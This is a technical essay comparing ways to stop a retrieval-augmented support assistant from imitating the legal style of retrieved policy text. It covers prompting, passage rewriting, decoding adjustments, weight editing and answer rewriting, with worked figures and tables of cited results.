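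D = (F for weak, legal − F for weak, plain) − (F for strong, legal − F for strong, plain)

Each bracketed term is the effect of the legal wording under one of the instructions. If D is positive, the stronger instruction reduces that effect. If D is about zero but formality is lower overall, the stronger instruction has made the assistant less formal in general without reducing the effect of the legal wording.

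The shop should also measure features that the instruction doesn't mention, such as average word length or the share of nouns. Otherwise, a model that avoids the six forbidden words but still writes like a lawyer would seem to have improved. The test questions should differ from those used to write the instruction. With 200 answers per condition, a pass rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the test could detect a large improvement but not one of two or three points. Another 400 answers would show whether repeating the stronger instruction after the policy helps.

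### Which aspects of style prompts control

Prompts should work best for controlling length, layout, forms of address and forbidden words, because the instruction can state exactly what counts as success. Models will still sometimes break these limits. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models with retrieved documents in the prompt, and the models followed between 80% and 86% of the constraints on output. If a model followed each of the shop's five checkable limits 85% of the time, and failures were independent, only about 44% of its answers would follow all five.

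Prompts control tone less predictably. The same models followed between 70% and 87% of the constraints on persona. The best did as well on persona as on output, while the weakest did much worse. A prompt that produces a friendly assistant with one model may therefore not do so with another.

Style prompts are least likely to control features that people rarely think to mention, such as function words, contractions and the density of first-person pronouns. Van Nuenen found that asking models to preserve an author's voice was fairly effective at stopping them from adding flourishes, but less effective at stopping them from removing these informal features. "Don't use legal terms" may therefore work better than "sound like a person". The shop can check whether an answer uses contractions if it asks for them directly, as in the third limit, but writing such a rule for every feature that makes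 prose sound friendly would be impractical.

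## What can be done outside the prompt?

An operator can rewrite the passages before the model receives them, change the method for choosing each token, edit the model, or rewrite the finished answer. Researchers have tested some of these methods with retrieved passages, but measured accuracy, language or copying rather than register.

### Rewriting the passages first

If the returns policy is already in plain English when it enters the prompt, the model has no legal prose to imitate. Contextual entrainment also doesn't make the word "reimbursement" more likely, because the word no longer appears in the context.

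QREAM, a rewriter that Li and colleagues developed to help models use retrieved documents, adapts the passages to each question. They built it in four steps:

1. A language model writes a background document for each of four sample questions. These documents demonstrate the desired style. The sample questions are unrelated to the user's question, so the rewriter has little reason to copy their content.
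2. The model receives these examples, the user's question and the top five retrieved passages, and rewrites the passages to suit the question. It then rewrites the first 100 tokens of its own output, and does so once more.
3. The model that will answer users' questions tries to answer from each rewrite. The researchers discard any rewrite that leads to a wrong answer. They score the rest on how closely the answer matches the correct one and on how many of the rewrite's facts the original passages support.
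4. The best rewrite for each training question becomes an example for training a model with 1 billion parameters. In use, this small model rewrites the passages in a single pass.

With Llama-3-8B answering the questions, the reported average accuracy on four datasets rose from 40.6% to 45.6%, although the four separate scores average 45.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight points on each of the two datasets whose questions combine several facts, and by two points or less on the other two, whose questions are simpler. Most questions about a returns policy resemble these simpler ones. The small rewriter increased the total time per question only from 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, while rewriting with the 8-billion-parameter model took 2.41 seconds.

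The rewrites were less reliable than the originals. GPT-4o judged that the source passages did not support 9.2% of the facts in the small model's rewrites. Without the checks in step 3, the figure was 14.8%. This measure catches only additions, so a rewrite that dropped "provided that the goods have not been subject to misuse" would get a perfect score if the source passage supported everything it kept. The training process may encourage such omissions, because the later rounds in step 2 use only the first 100 tokens of the previous rewrite.

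Li and colleagues scored the style of the passages but did not measure the style of the answers. Their score is the average log probability of the question's tokens given the document. Rewriting the documents raised it from −2.53 to −1.45 nats, making each token about 2.9 times as probable on average. The rewrites therefore fit the questions better, but a formal document and a friendly one could score equally well.

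The closest evidence on style comes from Tian's dialogues, where paraphrasing the earlier turns weakened the imitation but could also move replies towards the paraphrasing model's style. If paraphrasing retrieved passages has the same effect, the shop's answers might take on the rewriter's style instead of the lawyers'.

Rewriting can also help a model choose the right passage. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a true retrieved passage alongside a false one written by a language model. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly 19.4% of the time with the original true passage and 77.4% of the time with QREAM's rewrite of it. But the researchers rewrote only the true passage. The shop's software would have no way to detect that the forum post about 30 days was wrong, so it would rewrite that too and could make it more convincing.

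A returns policy rarely changes, so the shop could avoid most of these problems by having a person write a plain-English version once. A lawyer could check that version before it entered the search index, and using it would not slow down answers. This approach would be impractical for thousands of documents or for pages from the open web.

### Penalising unwanted tokens

Software can also change the model's token scores just before it chooses the next token. In their work on language drift, Li and colleagues did this with soft-constrained decoding, which makes tokens from the wrong language less likely without banning them:

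1. Before generation, software sorts the vocabulary into tokens of the target language, tokens of other languages, and neutral tokens such as digits and punctuation. It uses the tokens' characters or simple rules to do this.
2. The model writes its first few tokens normally, because constraints at the very start can produce repeated fragments of the prompt. The researchers set the constraint to begin at step 5.
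3. At each later step, the software multiplies the logits of target-language tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages by 0.9. Neutral tokens keep their original logits.
4. The usual decoding rule picks a token from the adjusted scores.

On Llama-3-8B, the method raised the share of HotpotQA answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6% when the target language was Chinese and the passages were in English, and it raised ROUGE from 0.182 to 0.306. Across all 27 combinations of dataset, target language and foreign passage language, between 90.6% and 98.8% of the model's answers were in the right language.

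Banning other languages completely worked less well. In the same Chinese test, ROUGE fell to 0.155 and the average length of the reasoning fell from 104 tokens to 39. With soft-constrained decoding, the average length rose to 135 tokens. The model may need some foreign words, such as names, to work through a question.

The formula has a weakness, because multiplying a negative logit by 0.9 raises it. Suppose a Chinese token has a logit of 10, an English one has a logit of 11, and no other tokens are possible. The adjustment raises the Chinese token's probability from 27% to 75%. If the logits are −10 and −9 instead, the adjustment lowers it from 27% to 5%. The good results suggest that the leading tokens usually had positive logits. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logits of unwanted tokens would avoid the problem.

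Register is much harder to control this way because it has no comparable list of tokens. English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian use different scripts, so software can sort most of their tokens by character, but formal and friendly English share nearly all their words. The phrase "at the Company's sole discretion" sounds legal, though "at", "the" and "company" are also conversational words. "Provided" is formal in "provided that the goods" and neutral in "the receipt you provided". The shop could penalise "pursuant" and "hereinafter", but it could not prevent long conditional sentences by listing their words.

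Copying is easier to target, because the phrases to avoid are already in the passage. A method called MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a sequence that appears in a set of blocked documents. If so, it tries the next most probable token. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, with blocked news articles placed in the prompt as retrieved text. They measured copying by giving the model the start of an article to continue. A method's win rate was the probability that it did better than another randomly chosen method on their measures of similarity.

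| Model and method | Win rate against copying | F1 on questions about the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary decoding | 25.4% | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, system prompt | 59.1% | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary decoding | 15.9% | 59.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, system prompt | 28.4% | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, MemFree | 62.8% | 51.4 |

In the larger model, MemFree reduced copying more than a system prompt did, but it lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, in both models. Some facts are hard to state without repeating the source's words. In the returns case, a filter that blocked "within sixty (60) days of delivery" might make the model give the wrong period. The models also sometimes got past the filter by misspelling a word or adding a space. MemFree could stop the support assistant from reciting a clause, but not from writing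 a new one in the same legal style.

### Reversing context-aware decoding

A method called context-aware decoding strengthens the effect of a passage on the answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, developed it for models that ignore a document and answer from memory. The software runs the model both with and without the document, then samples the next token from

softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it]

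Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values favour tokens that the document made more likely. Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions paired with documents in which the answer had been deliberately changed. LLaMA-30B, an early open model, gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α set to 1.

Context-aware decoding would probably also strengthen the passage's influence on style. In the "commence" example, the formal passages raised the log-odds of "commence" over "start" from −2 to −0.5. With α at 0.5, the log-odds become 1.5 × (−0.5) − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.25, which raises the probability of "commence" from 38% to 56%. An operator who uses the method to improve accuracy may therefore get prose that reads more like a legal document.

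Could the reverse weaken the style? Reversed context-aware decoding, whose formula appears in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), swaps the two terms:

softmax[(1 + α) × logits without the document − α × logits with it]

This starts from the answer the model would give without the document and moves further from the document, so it does more than remove the document's influence. Averaging the two sets of logits would be gentler, since it halves the influence.

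Unfortunately, both options treat facts and style the same way. Suppose the model must also choose between "60" and "30" for the number of days. The log-odds of "60" are −1 without the policy, because many shops allow 30 days, and 4 with it. The table combines these invented figures with those for "commence", with α set to 0.5.

| Decoding rule | Probability of "commence" | Probability of "60" |
|---|---|---|
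| Ordinary, with the policy | 38% | 98% |
| Context-aware | 56% | 99.8% |
| Average of the two sets of logits | 22% | 82% |
| Reversed context-aware | 6% | 3% |

Averaging makes "commence" less likely, but nearly one answer in five then gives the wrong number of days. Full reversal almost eliminates both "commence" and the correct number of days.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues also suggests that subtracting the effect of a text removes its facts as well as its wording. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on news articles so that it would memorise them, then used reversed context-aware decoding to stop it from reciting them. When the software retrieved the source article for every question, the model's F1 score on factual questions fell from 40.5 to 5.7. This was not a direct test of retrieval, because the model had learned the articles in training rather than receiving them in its prompt.

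These methods are also slow and can have side effects. Context-aware decoding requires two passes through the model, which doubles the computation, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). Wei and colleagues' reversed version ran at about half the normal speed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting one set of predictions from another can promote an implausible word if its probability in the subtracted set is tiny. Limiting the candidate words prevents this.

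The difference between two runs may also fail to isolate what a method's designers intend. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined contrastive decoding methods in models that describe images. These methods are meant to make invented objects less likely, but they raised the scores of those objects more often than they lowered them. Random noise of a similar size gave better results.

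A more promising contrast would use legal and plain-English versions of the same passage. Both contain the 60 days, so subtracting one version's logits from the other's should mostly preserve that fact while reducing the legal style. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for register. It also requires a plain-English version, which could go in the prompt instead.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reduces copying by combining a capable model with a smaller one trained only on openly licensed text, and limiting how far the output can depart from the smaller model's predictions. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens, so easy choices leave more room for difficult ones. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and in one pairing it slowed generation by only about 10%. But it addresses text memorised in training, not retrieved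 text. For the returns policy, the smaller model would need to know the shop's rules without having read the contract.

### Steering towards a sample of text

Instead of weakening the passage's style, software can try to strengthen the one the operator wants. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, built tables of the tokens that follow sequences of up to two tokens in *Don Quixote*, in news headlines and in research abstracts. While TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote a continuation of a short prompt, the software adjusted its logits:

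new logit = old logit + λ × Σₙ wₙ log Pₙ(token | preceding tokens)

Here Pₙ is the token's probability in the table for sequences of length n, wₙ is that table's weight, and λ sets the overall strength.

Ahmed measured style by perplexity, which is lower when the tables predict a text better. For *Don Quixote*, setting λ to 0.1 improved perplexity by 24.7%. Higher settings made the text repetitive or incoherent, and no setting above zero helped with the headlines or abstracts. Telling the model to write in the style of *Don Quixote* improved perplexity by 76.7%, but Ahmed tried prompting only for that book. An adapter trained on headlines improved perplexity for headlines by 93.3%.

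The poor results may come partly from the formula, which, as printed, penalises the words it is meant to encourage. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the software changes only the scores of tokens that appear in the tables. A token that follows the preceding words 20% of the time in *Don Quixote* therefore loses some of its score, while a token that never follows them loses nothing. This would explain why the generated text shared fewer words with the headlines as λ rose. A better version could compare each token's probability in the wanted style with its probability in ordinary text, and raise the scores of only the tokens that are more common in the wanted style.

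Perplexity was also a poor guide to quality. At λ = 0.4, one sample repeated the same sentences about rain and waves, yet it scored better for both style and fluency than the ordinary output. This version of the method failed, but other ways of adjusting the logits might work.

### Editing the model

Further training can change a model's behaviour more deeply. Training with passages present helped models follow the constraints in FollowRAG, and training on reworded passages made their answers more consistently correct, though neither aimed at register. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, instead edited the weights directly:

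1. They ran 10,000 instructions through the model, once normally and once with a system prompt describing a style, such as pessimistic.
2. In each layer, they recorded the internal activations at the last token, averaged the difference between the two conditions, and scaled it to a length of 1. This gave one candidate direction, r, for each layer.
3. They applied each candidate throughout the model and had GPT-4 choose the one that produced the style best.
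4. They changed each matrix W that adds information to the model's main stream of activations to W′ = W + α r rᵀ W.

The formula multiplies the part of each matrix's output that lies along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so this part became 2.1 to 2.4 times as large. A minus sign in the formula would suppress the style instead. The edit takes up no space in the prompt and does not slow the model down.

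Xu and Sheng write that editing made the model follow the style much better than system prompts did, but the results in their table show the opposite. Those results are for Llama-3-8B, averaged over eight styles that included happy, concise, poetic and French.

| Method | Answers in the requested style | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No style control | 0% | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
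| Preference training (DPO) | 82% | 7.71 |
| Editing | 95% | 7.13 |
| Editing, then DPO | 96% | 7.95 |

GPT-4 gave both scores, under instructions to reject an answer only if the style was clearly missing. Editing did better than a system prompt only when the researchers combined two styles. Adding the directions for pessimistic and poetic text worked 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a system prompt. Editing also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by about three points in both models tested, a drop that matters for an assistant that quotes a shop's rules.

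None of these tests included a retrieved passage. An edit acts on every token, so it might counter the influence of legal prose better than an instruction at the top of a long prompt, but the tests provide no evidence of this.

The shop could also use the method to remove a style. It would compare the model's activations with the legal policy in the prompt to those with the plain-English version, then suppress the difference. Because both versions contain the same facts, the difference should mostly represent style. However, the part of the model that responds to legal text may not be the part that produces it, as *Atomic Literary Styling* found for literary prose.

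### Rewriting the finished answer

The last option is to have the model write its answer, then ask it or another model to change the style. The second prompt contains the draft and the style instruction but not the policy, so the only legal prose in the context is whatever the model copied into the draft.

Li and colleagues used a second pass of this kind when they translated wrong-language answers. Translation put every answer in the right language, but soft-constrained decoding scored higher on ROUGE in all 27 combinations for Llama-3-8B. A second pass can reword an answer but can't recover a fact that the first pass missed. Giving the second pass the policy too would let it correct the facts, but would also bring back the legal prose.

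Rewriting can lose facts too. In the headphones case, the second pass might turn the legal reply into "Sorry about that! We'll repair, replace or refund your headphones." This is friendly, but the customer may think that she can choose a refund and that misuse doesn't matter. Some of the paraphrases in Tian's experiments lost important content in the same way.

The second pass can also break citations. Suppose one sentence in a draft links to the returns policy and another links to the delivery page. If the second pass merges them and keeps only one link, a customer who follows it will find support for only half of the claim. Software can check that every link is still there, but a person or another model has to check that each one still supports the words beside it.

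The second pass also adds its own style, as van Nuenen's models did when they edited personal stories, so a shop that asks only for a "better" reply might get a less friendly one. It would do better to ask for specific changes and to rewrite only the drafts that fail a style check, which would also save time. It should then compare the facts in each rewrite with those in the draft to catch both lost and invented conditions.

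### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main risk | Tested with retrieved passages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting passages (QREAM) | A trained rewriter | 0.02 seconds per question | Invented or lost facts | Yes, for accuracy |
| Soft-constrained decoding | Access to logits and a list of tokens | Extra arithmetic at each token | No suitable list for register | Yes, for language |
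| Blocking copied phrases (MemFree) | Control of decoding | 1% to 8% slower | Lost facts and odd spellings | Yes, for copying |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | Access to logits | About half the speed | Loss of the document's facts | No, only with memorised articles |
| n-gram control | Access to logits and a sample of the style | Extra arithmetic at each token | Incoherent text | No |
| Single-direction editing | Access to weights and 10,000 instructions | One-off preparation | Lower quality and truthfulness | No |
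| Rewriting the answer | A second request to a model | Another full answer | Lost facts and misplaced citations | Yes, for language |

Wei and colleagues tested only open models because operators can't always change the decoding or training of proprietary ones. Operators of proprietary models may therefore be able to rewrite only the retrieved passages or the model's answer. They could compare both kinds of rewriting with the paraphrase control, scoring each for formality, correct conditions and working citations.
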